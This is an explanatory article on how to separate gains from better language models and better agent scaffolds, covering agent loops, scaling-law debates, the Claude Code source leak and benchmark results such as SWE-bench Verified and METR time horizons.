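# Better models or better scaffolding: how to tell where progress in language models comes from

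## What a scaffold adds to a language model

Large language models, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, are neural networks that continue text. Developers first offered them mainly for answering questions and now also sell them for longer work, such as repairing software or researching a topic on the web. A model cannot do this work alone because it produces only text. Another program, called a scaffold or harness, has to extract commands from that text, run them and return the results to the model. When this year's product finishes a task that last year's could not, the gain may come from the model, the scaffold, or how well the two work together, and people who follow the field disagree about how much each contributes. Some critics hold that the models have stalled and that scaffolds explain most of the rise in test scores.

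### One call to a model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (roughly four tokens for every three English words), and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software that serves the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the output is complete. Because the choice is random, two identical calls can give different answers.

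In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) divide a call to a model into two parts. The input context is everything the model receives: instructions, the task, its own earlier outputs and the results of earlier commands. The output context is everything it generates in reply. Both have to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call. They list a window of 200,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger window can hold *The Lord of the Rings* with about 400,000 tokens to spare.

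A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. Its weights, the numbers that training sets, don't change with use. An earlier exchange affects a new answer only if someone includes it in the new input, and much of what a scaffold does follows from this.

### How developers make one

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The developer has the network predict each next token in a very large body of text, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model. Given a bug report, a base model may well continue it with more complaints in the same style, because such text often continues that way.

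Further training turns the base model into one people can use. Developers commonly train it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at a problem, the program marks each one, and training shifts the weights to make outputs like the successful ones more likely. Mathematics suits this method well because a final answer is right or wrong, and code suits it if someone has written tests.

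*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated pipeline that collects checkable software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The pipeline pairs a reported fault with the change that repaired it, then runs the tests that came with the change. It keeps the pair only if at least one test fails before the repair, all the tests that failed before pass after it, and no test that passed before now fails. About 450,000 candidate changes yielded 21,336 tasks, and a model's attempt at any of them can be graded without a human marker.

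The *model* is the network with the weights it has after all of this training. A *base model* is the network after pretraining only.

### A bug fix in six calls

The smallest useful scaffold is a loop. Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues write one in about 60 lines of Python in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*. The program sends a list of messages to the model, picks the command out of the reply, runs it, adds the reply and the command's output to the list, and sends the longer list back. It stops when the command is "exit". mini-SWE-agent is a real scaffold built this way, and its central component takes about 100 lines, according to its project page, *Nano SWE Agent*.

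Badertdinov and colleagues use an only slightly larger scaffold, which consists of a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands) and a few special commands for opening, searching and editing files. Their prompt includes a short worked example to show the model the format. The example is tidier than real work, but every step is visible.

The prompt begins with instructions. Each reply must contain some reasoning and exactly one command, a special command submits the result, and it is a good idea to reproduce the fault before repairing it. The prompt then gives the task, which is to fix a faulty script that should print the first ten prime numbers.

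In the first call, the model's reply contains a plan to reproduce the problem and a command that creates an empty file. The scaffold runs the command and returns a notice that the file exists, along with the current directory. In the second call, the model receives everything so far, and its reply contains an edit command that puts the faulty script into the file. The scaffold runs this command and returns the file, now 16 numbered lines long. The third command runs the script, which outputs 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13.

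The fourth reply identifies 4, 6, 8 and 9 as wrong and traces them to line 4, where the script looks for divisors between 2 and the square root of the number. Python's `range` leaves out its upper end, so for 9, whose root is 3, the script tries only 2 and treats 9 as prime. For 4, 6 and 8 it tries no divisors. The command in this reply replaces line 4 with a version that adds 1 to the upper end. The fifth command runs the script again, and the scaffold returns the correct list, from 2 to 29. The sixth reply goes through a checklist from the prompt and ends with the submit command. The scaffold then collects the changes to the files and closes the session.

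*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) represents each turn *i* of such a run as a triple (*T<sub>i</sub>*, *A<sub>i</sub>*, *O<sub>i</sub>*), where *T<sub>i</sub>* is the model's reasoning about the next step, *A<sub>i</sub>* is the command or commands it writes, and *O<sub>i</sub>* is the resulting output. In the fourth turn above, *T* is the remark about the square root, *A* is the edit to line 4, and *O* is the new listing of the file. The model produces *T* and *A*. The computer produces *O*, which reaches the model only because the scaffold puts it into the next input. Some scaffolds shorten it first; the one in *TraceGraph* (2026), for example, cuts long outputs.

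Badertdinov and colleagues also report a failure that shows how the work is divided between model and scaffold. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a small model specialised for programming, kept writing the computer's replies itself and got stuck in a loop of formatting errors. One of the replies it wrote was a "File updated" notice, which doesn't change any file when it comes from the model.

Real repairs follow much the same course, with more searching. In a run that Badertdinov and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to correct a plotting function in scikit-rf, a library for radio-frequency engineering. It first searched for the function's name and found it at line 4,830 of a file 8,517 lines long. It opened the file there, replaced a wrong variable in two lines, spent three turns finding the tests, ran them and submitted. It never wrote a script to reproduce the fault, and in the checklist in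 its last reply it listed "code inspection" as the substitute. Other runs look more like the prime-number repair. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes a scaffold of the same name, which has its own editing and viewing commands. Of the tasks that the scaffold solved with GPT-4, 156 began with the same three moves as that repair, which were to create a file, edit it and run it.

### What fuller scaffolds add

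Commercial and research scaffolds usually do more than run the loop. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues include shell access, search tools, memory management, written guidance for particular kinds of task, calls to other models, and procedures for combining several attempts. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, express the same idea as A = ⟨M, H⟩, where an agent A is a model M together with a harness H. They divide H into six parts: what the model can observe, how the harness assembles its context, the control loop, the available actions, state storage, and verification. Some companies that train models also build scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and can then train a model inside their own scaffold.

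Most of the common additions would have made little difference to the prime-number script, but they matter for larger jobs.

SWE-agent's documentation describes an edit command that rejects any change that would leave the code syntactically invalid. If the model had dropped a bracket in line 4, this check would have caught it immediately, while a plain shell would have shown the error only when the script next ran. SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, so a 16-line script fits in one view. Printing all 8,517 lines of the scikit-rf file would have filled the model's input with text that would be sent again with every later call.

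*Context summaries.* In a plain loop the input grows with every turn, and a long job can outgrow the context window. The usual remedy, as Belcak and colleagues describe it, is to summarize and restart. When the conversation passes a set length (36,000 tokens in one of their settings), the scaffold has the model summarize the state of the work, then opens a new conversation containing only the original task and that summary. OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, manages the history with components called condensers. Six short turns about prime numbers would be too little text to trigger a summary. Summaries also lose information, and if one omitted the list of wrong primes, the model would have to run the script again.

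*Stored notes.* A scaffold can let the model save text to a file and read it back later, even in another session. For the prime-number job, a note might record that line 4 probably contains the bug and that the fix still needs testing. Developers can also write notes for the model in advance. A page on common Python mistakes, read before the first command, might have pointed out that `range` excludes its upper limit.

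*Planning lists.* Gupta and Peng's *Warp scores 75.8% on SWE-bench Verified!* describes how the scaffold of Warp, their company's programming tool, has the model write a to-do list for jobs with several steps. Here the list would have held four or five entries, from reproducing the fault to submitting the fix. It keeps the later steps in the input during a long job, when a model may otherwise submit a repair without testing it. The checklist in Badertdinov and colleagues' prompt has a little of the same effect without extra software.

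The scaffold can call a helper model for part of the job, either a second model or the same one with different instructions. One helper might search the files and report only the relevant lines. Another might review the new line 4 and suggest testing 25 and 49. Like 9, these are squares of primes, so the old loop would have failed on them too.

*Repeated attempts.* The same prompt can lead to different results, so a scaffold can run the whole job five times, for example, and choose among them. A majority vote selects the answer most runs agree on, such as the list of numbers the script prints. Best-of-*k* selection uses a scoring method, such as a test the model wrote or another model's judgement, and takes the attempt with the highest score. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Neither method can produce a repair that none of the runs found.

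### Reasoning tokens

Many current models write reasoning tokens, text that works through a problem, before they give their answer. Belcak and colleagues call this text a thinking trace and count it as part of the output of a call. Reasoning tokens are hard to classify because, like a scaffold, they improve answers by adding steps at the time of use. But they are part of the model, because the weights produce them in a single call with no outside software, and much of the skill in using them comes from reinforcement learning of the kind described above.

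The line between model and scaffold is not always sharp. In the prime-number example, the model also writes the reasoning before each command, but the scaffold requests that reasoning in the prompt and copies it into every later input. The instruction "think step by step" was also part of the scaffold. Users once added it to prompts to get written reasoning from models whose training had not led them to produce it routinely.

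Reasoning tokens require computation even when they are counted as part of the model. Each one takes another pass through the network, and that pass requires more computation as the context grows. Belcak and colleagues measured three models with openly available weights and found that a token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Many providers let the user choose how much reasoning a model does. The experiments in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* used the medium setting to hold down costs. Computation used while a model works on a task, rather than during training, is called run-time compute.

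### What a benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage solved. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming benchmarks, consists of 500 real bugs from GitHub projects, so each is worth 0.2 percentage points. Each submission has to pass tests that the model can't see. The model's claims about its work don't affect the score. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the marker checks for a reservation in the airline's database.

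Some benchmarks, such as multiple-choice tests, need only one model call per task. The wording of the prompt can still change the score, but little else outside the model can. Agent benchmarks require a scaffold as well. Without one, GPT-4.1 could have guessed at a repair for the plotting function, but it could not have opened the file or run a test. An agent benchmark therefore scores a *system*, the model and its scaffold together. Anthropic likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model working together.

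The organisers of SWE-bench accept entries from any kind of system, and their leaderboard has included both simple loops and elaborate systems that make several attempts and review them. To help people compare models, they added a separate list, Bash Only, on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. These scores still measure a model and a scaffold together, but the small scaffold is the same for every model. Settings that seem minor, such as a step limit, are also part of the scaffold. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* allowed each run 75 steps, so a model that needed 80 would have failed because of the limit rather than its weights.

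The people who build these systems also have trouble interpreting the scores. According to *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), a post on Google's developer blog, developers new to the work commonly change something in a harness, see the overall score move by a few percentage points, and cannot tell why.

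## Stating the claim that models have stalled so that it can be tested

People who say that language models have stalled may be making any of three claims. The pretraining claim is that larger pretraining runs are no longer worthwhile, because using ten times the computation in the first stage of training improves the model too little. The plateau claim is that the finished model, after all of its training, has stopped improving. The scaffold claim, which is milder, is that models are still improving but most of the gains in systems have come from scaffolds.

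Reinforcement learning could keep improving models after their pretraining had stopped growing, so the pretraining claim can be true while the plateau claim is false. The scaffold claim can be true while the other two are false, if models improved steadily but scaffolds contributed more. When critics assert all three claims at once and defenders answer with a single chart of rising scores, the two sides are mostly not arguing about the same claim.

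### Whether larger pretraining runs still pay

A "scaling law" is a regular relation between a model's performance and its number of weights and the amount of data and computation used to train it. For several years, developers relied on these laws as they made each model larger than the last. Within one week in November 2024, three news organisations reported that the gains from making models larger were shrinking.

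Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* recounts a report in The Information that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own laboratory, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, but Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes him as adding, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

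Bloomberg's account, which TechCentral republished, has the most detail, all of it from unnamed people. Orion fell short on coding questions that were not in its training data, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it on. An upcoming version of Google's Gemini was below the company's expectations. Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and found that it beat the older version by less than its size and running costs warranted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast that week that scaling laws were "empirical regularities" and that he would bet on them continuing but was not certain.

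OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was expensive: Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, lists $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. It also disappointed programmers. Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

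The comparison with GPT-4 was a little unfair to GPT-4.5, though. *Notes and updates on GPT 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the increase in pretraining computation at about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If every tenfold increase produced the same improvement, the step to GPT-4.5 should have looked half as big as the step to GPT-4, even if the scaling laws still held.

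*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, tests whether GPT-4.5 fell short of what its scale would predict. The post points out that Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Their training methods can't have changed much in that time, so differences between them come mostly from scale. tmychow fits a relation between pretraining computation and benchmark scores to these models, extends it from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the computation, and finds GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it. This assumes that a trend from Meta's models holds for OpenAI's. But it offers a plausible explanation for the disappointment with GPT-4.5, which is that pretraining still worked and other methods had become much cheaper.

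GPT-5, released in August 2025, fits that reading. Transformer estimates that it would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations of pretraining to follow the old pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained it with less computation than its immediate predecessor, which had not happened with any earlier GPT.

Epoch explains this by the cost of the alternatives. Until recently, most developers spent about 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on all later training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made the later training much more productive. Epoch estimates that developers can now get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training now takes $20 million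 of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but that would have required more experiments and training data, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding.

These figures are rough because the tenfold saving varies by benchmark and the estimate covers only the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments.

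Transformer reports that some people took GPT-5 as confirmation that scaling was dead, though many in the industry disagreed. Epoch AI expected the decline in training computation to be temporary. Further training could grow quickly only while it was a small share of the total, and Epoch doubted that this growth could last much more than a year. It therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5.

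The evidence supports a narrow version of the pretraining claim. Around 2025, extra money spent on pretraining seems to have improved models less than the same money spent on later training. This doesn't show that larger pretraining runs had stopped improving models. Later training also changes the weights, so any gain from it is an improvement in the model itself.

### Whether finished models have stopped improving

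People were most receptive to the plateau claim when GPT-5 came out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for decades that neural networks need to work with explicit rules, called the model "the latest incremental advance", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is here and Gary Marcus is not impressed*. The evidence in Marcus's *GPT 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* is mostly errors that users posted within hours, along with benchmarks on which the model did poorly.

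Less hostile observers were also underwhelmed. Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that the evaluators he considers most reliable in their own fields had settled on calling the model "an incremental improvement". One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, did not find it noticeably better at mathematics.

The plateau claim, however, requires no improvement at all, so even an incremental improvement contradicts it. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that GPT-5 was not a big step up from GPT-4, but that this doesn't show that progress has stalled. A release also looks smaller when several others came shortly before it. If a developer releases a model every few months, each step will be small, but together they can add up to a large one.

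A list of ridiculous errors has a similar weakness. It shows that a model is unreliable, which may matter more to a user than any benchmark, but it doesn't show that models have stopped improving. To show that, the critic would have to give the same questions to the model's predecessor and compare how many errors each makes.

Marcus does not now hold the plateau claim in its strict form. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) called it pretty impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and said that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". He labelled this judgement very tentative. He wanted to know how robust the new abilities were, expected plenty of problems on open-ended real-world tasks, and denied that success on a benchmark proved human-like general intelligence.

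### Marcus's argument from the Claude Code leak

Marcus's main position is the scaffold claim. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, he says that "most of the progress in the last couple of years" came from something other than scaling. He says people call it the harness, "but that harness is really symbolic AI". Symbolic AI is the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules for a computer to follow. His examples are loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. One position paper also ranks the scaffold above the model outright.

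On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code, and the file exposed the program's source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The code looked like concrete evidence for Marcus's view, and the next month he drew a large conclusion from it in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*.

He starts from the premise that Claude Code is the biggest advance since language models themselves. He writes that the centre of Claude Code is a "3,167 line kernel called print.ts", which matches patterns with a huge conditional that has 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. This is classical symbolic AI, which Anthropic resorted to, on his account, because a language model alone is too erratic where patterns have to be right. He concludes that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" and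 owes its success to being neurosymbolic, meaning it combines a neural network with symbolic methods. He says investors should take note, because small additions of symbolic AI can do more than scaling.

The numbers match those in Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, which attacks the quality of Anthropic's code, but the article describes the 3,167 lines differently, as a single function in print.ts. A programmer who went through the function found the agent's run loop, along with code for rate limits, login to Amazon's cloud service, plugin loading, switching between models, and handling user interruptions. Nearly all of this is housekeeping. The article's example of pattern matching is a line in a different file that searches a user's message for swear words to detect frustration.

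Other readers of the leak see different parts of the program as central. *Claude Code Exposed* (bits-bytes-nn, 2026) picks query.ts, a 1,729-line version of the basic agent loop that also shortens the conversation when it grows too long. *Claude Code Internals*, an anonymous guide to the same code, treats QueryEngine.ts as central and describes query.ts as the part that communicates with the model.

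The line counts in all of these accounts may be unreliable. Tech Trenches reports 46,000 lines for QueryEngine.ts, while bits-bytes-nn reports 1,295. The larger number is probably the file's size in bytes, since 46,000 bytes over 1,295 lines is about 36 characters a line, which is normal for code. Tech Trenches also reports 64,464 lines for the whole core, less than the 100,000 it gives for three of the files.

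Marcus is right that the scaffold is ordinary rule-based software, but so is the 60-line loop in the previous section, and so is nearly every program that calls a language model. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) describes the field as a "broad church". If any loop around a neural network counts as neuro-symbolic, that label can't explain why Claude Code outperforms the many other programs that also qualify.

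The leaked code does contain features that could plausibly make a model more successful. As bits-bytes-nn describes it, a user can require that the tests pass before the program stops. If they fail, the scaffold sends the error back and the model tries again. When a reply hits its length limit, the scaffold raises the limit from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and if that isn't enough, it prompts the model to continue, up to three times. Each feature could let a model finish a job that would otherwise fail. The source code doesn't show how often this happens, or whether an older model would have finished the same jobs with the same help.

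The choice between scaling and symbolic software also omits the further training that, according to Epoch, made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less computation. Claude Code might have improved because Anthropic trained better models through reinforcement learning, which is neither a larger pretraining run nor a better scaffold. Marcus could point out that this training relies on programs that mark the answers, which are also symbolic. That is true, but these programs run during training and their effect ends up in the weights, so it would remain if someone moved the model to a plain scaffold.

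Marcus's comments on Astra raise the same difficulty. He found it extraordinarily vindicating that the model builds symbolic descriptions of the world. The evidence came from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports results on a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra wrote the rules of each game as compact logical statements and developed its own shorthand for keeping track of them. The symbols Marcus credited in April were in software around the model, but those he credited in September were in text the model itself produced, which counts in favour of better models.

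The same tests show how much a scaffold can matter. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in another scaffold, which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The weights were the same both times, so the difference of 37.2 percentage points can't come from them.

### Why the size of a scaffold does not show its contribution

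The leaked code drew interest partly because half a million lines seems like a lot for a tool that supposedly leaves the thinking to a model. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an analysis in which only about 1.6% of Claude Code was logic for AI decisions and the other 98.4% was operational software, such as safety controls, tool management and context management. These percentages don't measure how much the model and the software each contribute to the tool's performance.

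Much of that software doesn't raise test scores. Claude Code has a graphical interface that runs in the terminal, a permission system and a client for outside tools. The permission system may lower scores if it stops the program to ask for approval. These features are useful, but a benchmark that only checks whether a bug is fixed gives no points for them.

The core of an agent can be very small. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), the central loop of a research agent called Ark takes 18 lines. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code gives its model 43 tools, while mini-SWE-agent gives its model only the command line. mini-SWE-agent has roughly 100 lines, but its reported results on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems about a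 thousand times its size. Barbaste and colleagues warn that the results can't be used to rank the scaffolds, because they are self-reported and come from different models at different dates, but they do show that a high score doesn't require a large program.

Small pieces of code can also have large effects that a count of lines would miss. Tech Trenches quotes a comment in the leaked files about automatic summaries that failed repeatedly, 3,272 times in a row in one session, and wasted about 250,000 model calls a day worldwide. Three lines of code fixed the problem by stopping the attempts after a set number of failures.

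Besides, the argument from size would favour the model if we applied it to both sides. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, compared with 500,000 lines of code. But this comparison doesn't show where progress comes from, and neither does the number of lines alone.

### Two comparisons that can test the scaffold claim

A contribution shows up when one part changes and the other stays the same. Write *Y*(*m*, *s*) for the score of model *m* in scaffold *s*. An old system scores *Y*(old, old) and a new one *Y*(new, new), and the difference between them is the gain that everyone wants to explain. Two further scores are informative:

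- *Y*(new, old) is the score of the new model in the old scaffold, or in a plain loop if the old scaffold is no longer available. Subtracting *Y*(old, old) gives the gain from changing only the model.
- *Y*(old, new) is the score of the old model in the new scaffold. Subtracting *Y*(old, old) gives the gain from changing only the scaffold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old system solves 20% of a set of tasks and the new one solves 70%. The gain is 50 percentage points, so "most of it" means more than 25. If the scaffold claim is true, the old model will score above 45% in the new scaffold, and the new model will score below 45% in the old one. The plateau claim is stricter: if it is true and nothing but the model and the scaffold changed, the old model should score about 70% in the new scaffold, and the new model should score about 20% in the old one.

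| Claim | Old model in a new scaffold | New model in a plain scaffold | Future trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs no longer pay | No prediction | Improves while later training still helps | Gains slow once the cheap gains from later training run out |
| Finished models have stopped improving | Nearly matches the new system | No better than the old model there | Agent scores rise only with scaffolds or computation; scores on single-call tests stay flat |
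| Scaffolds supply most of the gain | Closes most of the gap | Closes less than half of the gap | Agent scores follow work on scaffolds; scores on single-call tests rise slowly |
| Models supply most of the gain | Closes less than half of the gap | Closes most of the gap | Agent scores rise with new models even in plain scaffolds |

In practice, both mixed pairs could score 30% if the new scaffold helps only a model that is good enough to use it. Neither the model nor the scaffold would then account for most of the gain on its own. Still, people can run these experiments, and METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, did so when it tested Claude Code against simpler scaffolds. The pretraining claim needs a different experiment, which compares models that had different pretraining but the same further training. Few people outside the large developers could afford it.

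### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The usual reply to all talk of stalling is a chart of rising scores, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is a good one to take because it doesn't depend on a single benchmark. Epoch AI combines results from many tests by estimating an ability *C<sub>m</sub>* for each model and a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>* for each benchmark. The expected score is

σ(*α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*)),

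where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and *α<sub>b</sub>* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Because easy and hard tests share one scale, Epoch can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together.

GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 125.8 on this index, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 167, a rise of about 41 points in three and a half years, or roughly 12 points a year. A rise this large is hard to reconcile with the claim that progress as a whole has stopped. Because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, however, these scores don't mean that Astra is a third better than GPT-4.

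The index can't settle the scaffold claim, because some of its benchmarks are agent benchmarks, which score whole systems. Suppose that the ability behind such a score is a sum, *M* + *S*, where *M* comes from the model and *S* from the scaffold. The fit uses only the total, so the index would be the same whether a rise of 41 consisted of 35 points from *M* and 6 from *S*, or 6 from *M* and 35 from *S*.

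More benchmarks of the same kind would not help, because models are usually tested in scaffolds from the same period. The index would rise whether better models or better scaffolds had produced most of the gains, and it would also rise if systems used more computation on each task.

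## Keeping the scaffold fixed and changing the model

The simplest way to test the scaffold claim is to write one plain scaffold and run every new model in it. If scores rise while the scaffold, the tasks and the limits on each run stay the same, the scaffold can't be the cause. The model may have improved, it may spend more computation on each task, or the test may be flawed, for example because its answers leaked into the training data.

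Two series of measurements come close to this design. One runs models on SWE-bench Verified in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code. The other, by METR, covers more kinds of work and goes back to GPT-2, released in 2019, but METR has changed its scaffold several times.

### SWE-bench Verified in a hundred lines

The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from a set of 2,294 issues in 12 Python projects. According to SWE-bench, human annotators checked that each task has a clear description and correct tests, and that an engineer could solve it from the information given.

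In a post on GPT-5, SWE-bench (2025) published the code and settings of mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the bash shell. If a reply doesn't contain exactly one command, the agent sends back a reminder of the format. Each command runs in a fresh shell, so a change of directory doesn't carry over to the next command. When a command prints 10,000 characters or more, the model receives only the first and last 5,000. A run ends when the model submits its work, takes 250 steps or spends $3. Every model gets the same prompt, which is less minimal than the code. It recommends a five-step workflow, from finding the relevant files to testing edge cases, and includes examples of useful commands.

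The longest list of results is *SWE-bench Verified*, a table dated 1 September 2026 from Vals AI, a company that tests models. It has 88 entries, 84 of them run in mini-SWE-agent, and five of those 84 are shown below. The last three columns group the tasks by how long human reviewers thought a fix would take an engineer.

| Model | Released | All 500 tasks | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 h (261 tasks) | 1 to 4 h (42 tasks) |
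|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | March 2025 | 7.8% | 14% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

Command A and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in the same month, but their scores differ by 46.6 points, so part of the spread in the table comes from differences between developers rather than progress over time. Successive models from one developer are better evidence of progress. Anthropic's Opus models scored 76.4%, 78.2%, 82.0%, 88.6% and 97.0% over about eight months. OpenAI went from 69.0% with GPT-5 to 82.6% with GPT-5.5 and 96.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's smaller Flash models improved much less, scoring 78.8%, 79.6%, 80.8% and 80.0% from version 3.5 to 3.8, and someone who looked only at those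 models could reasonably argue that progress had plateaued.

Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, the score rose by 28 points, or 140 tasks. More than 80 of those were tasks that take an engineer 15 minutes to an hour. The steepest rise was on tasks that take one to four hours, where the number solved went from 11 to 38 out of 42. (Only three tasks take longer than that. GPT-5 solved one and Opus 5 solved all three.) The rise on long tasks counts against the scaffold claim, because planning lists, stored notes and context summaries should matter most there, and mini-SWE-agent has none of them.

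Longer runs don't explain the whole rise either. Vals AI left most settings at each provider's default, so it did not hold run-time compute constant, but it recorded token use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.2 points higher than GPT-5 while using fewer tokens per task, about 512,000 compared with about 575,000. This comparison is rough because a token may take more computation in one model than in another.

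SWE-bench's own Bash Only list provides an older starting point. In OpenLM's copy of the results, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 21.62% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting solved 65.0%, a gain of 43 points in under nine months.

The two lists' scores for GPT-5 differ by four points, so any difference between a score on one list and a score on the other is only approximate. SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent aren't necessarily comparable. Version 1 extracts the command from the model's text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in tool-calling format. The spending limits also seem to differ, since Vals AI reports an average cost of $4.00 per task for one model, above SWE-bench's cap of $3.

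A rise in one small scaffold might be peculiar to that scaffold. An earlier series, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark*, ran the same 500 tasks in the much larger SWE-agent. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 27.2% and GPT-5 scored 68.8%, a gain of 41.6 points. The gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was therefore about the same in both scaffolds, although *mini-swe-agent*, the smaller scaffold's project page, describes that scaffold as a hundredth of the size of SWE-agent.

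Opus 5 left only 15 tasks unsolved, some of which may have faulty tests, so the benchmark has little room left to show improvement, and Vals AI has stopped running new models on it. Leaked answers may also have raised some of the scores. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed faulty tasks in a harder benchmark and cut off the internet during runs so that models could not download the published fixes. They ran five of their eleven systems in mini-SWE-agent, and on the 51 hardest tasks those five scored from 52.9% (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 88.2% (Kimi K3). These results show large differences between models in one scaffold under much stricter conditions, but they don't measure progress over time because all five models are recent.

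### The same models in their developers' scaffolds

Few people use these models through a bare shell loop. If the developers' own scaffolds are much better, a list like Vals AI's could miss a good part of what current systems can do.

Vals AI tested two models in a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and in commercial ones, and the minimal scaffold did at least as well in all three comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in Codex and 76.2% in the scaffold from Factory, a company that sells programming agents.

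Mini-SWE-agent also cost more to run. Opus 4.8 took $1.92 and more than nine minutes per task in mini-SWE-agent, compared with $0.67 and a little over two minutes in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 cost about twice as much in mini-SWE-agent as in Codex. The native scaffolds may have led the models to stop sooner, and might have matched mini-SWE-agent's scores if they had spent as much. The gap for Opus 4.8 is also only 14 tasks, which a second run could narrow or reverse. These pairs are therefore decent evidence that the two models don't need a large scaffold to score well on this benchmark, but poor evidence that a bare loop is better than Claude Code.

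### METR's time horizons

A benchmark that was hard in 2024 may be nearly useless two years later, because scores can't rise past 100%. METR gets around this by putting tasks of very different lengths on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish such tasks in a few minutes, because the horizon measures their difficulty by how long they take humans.

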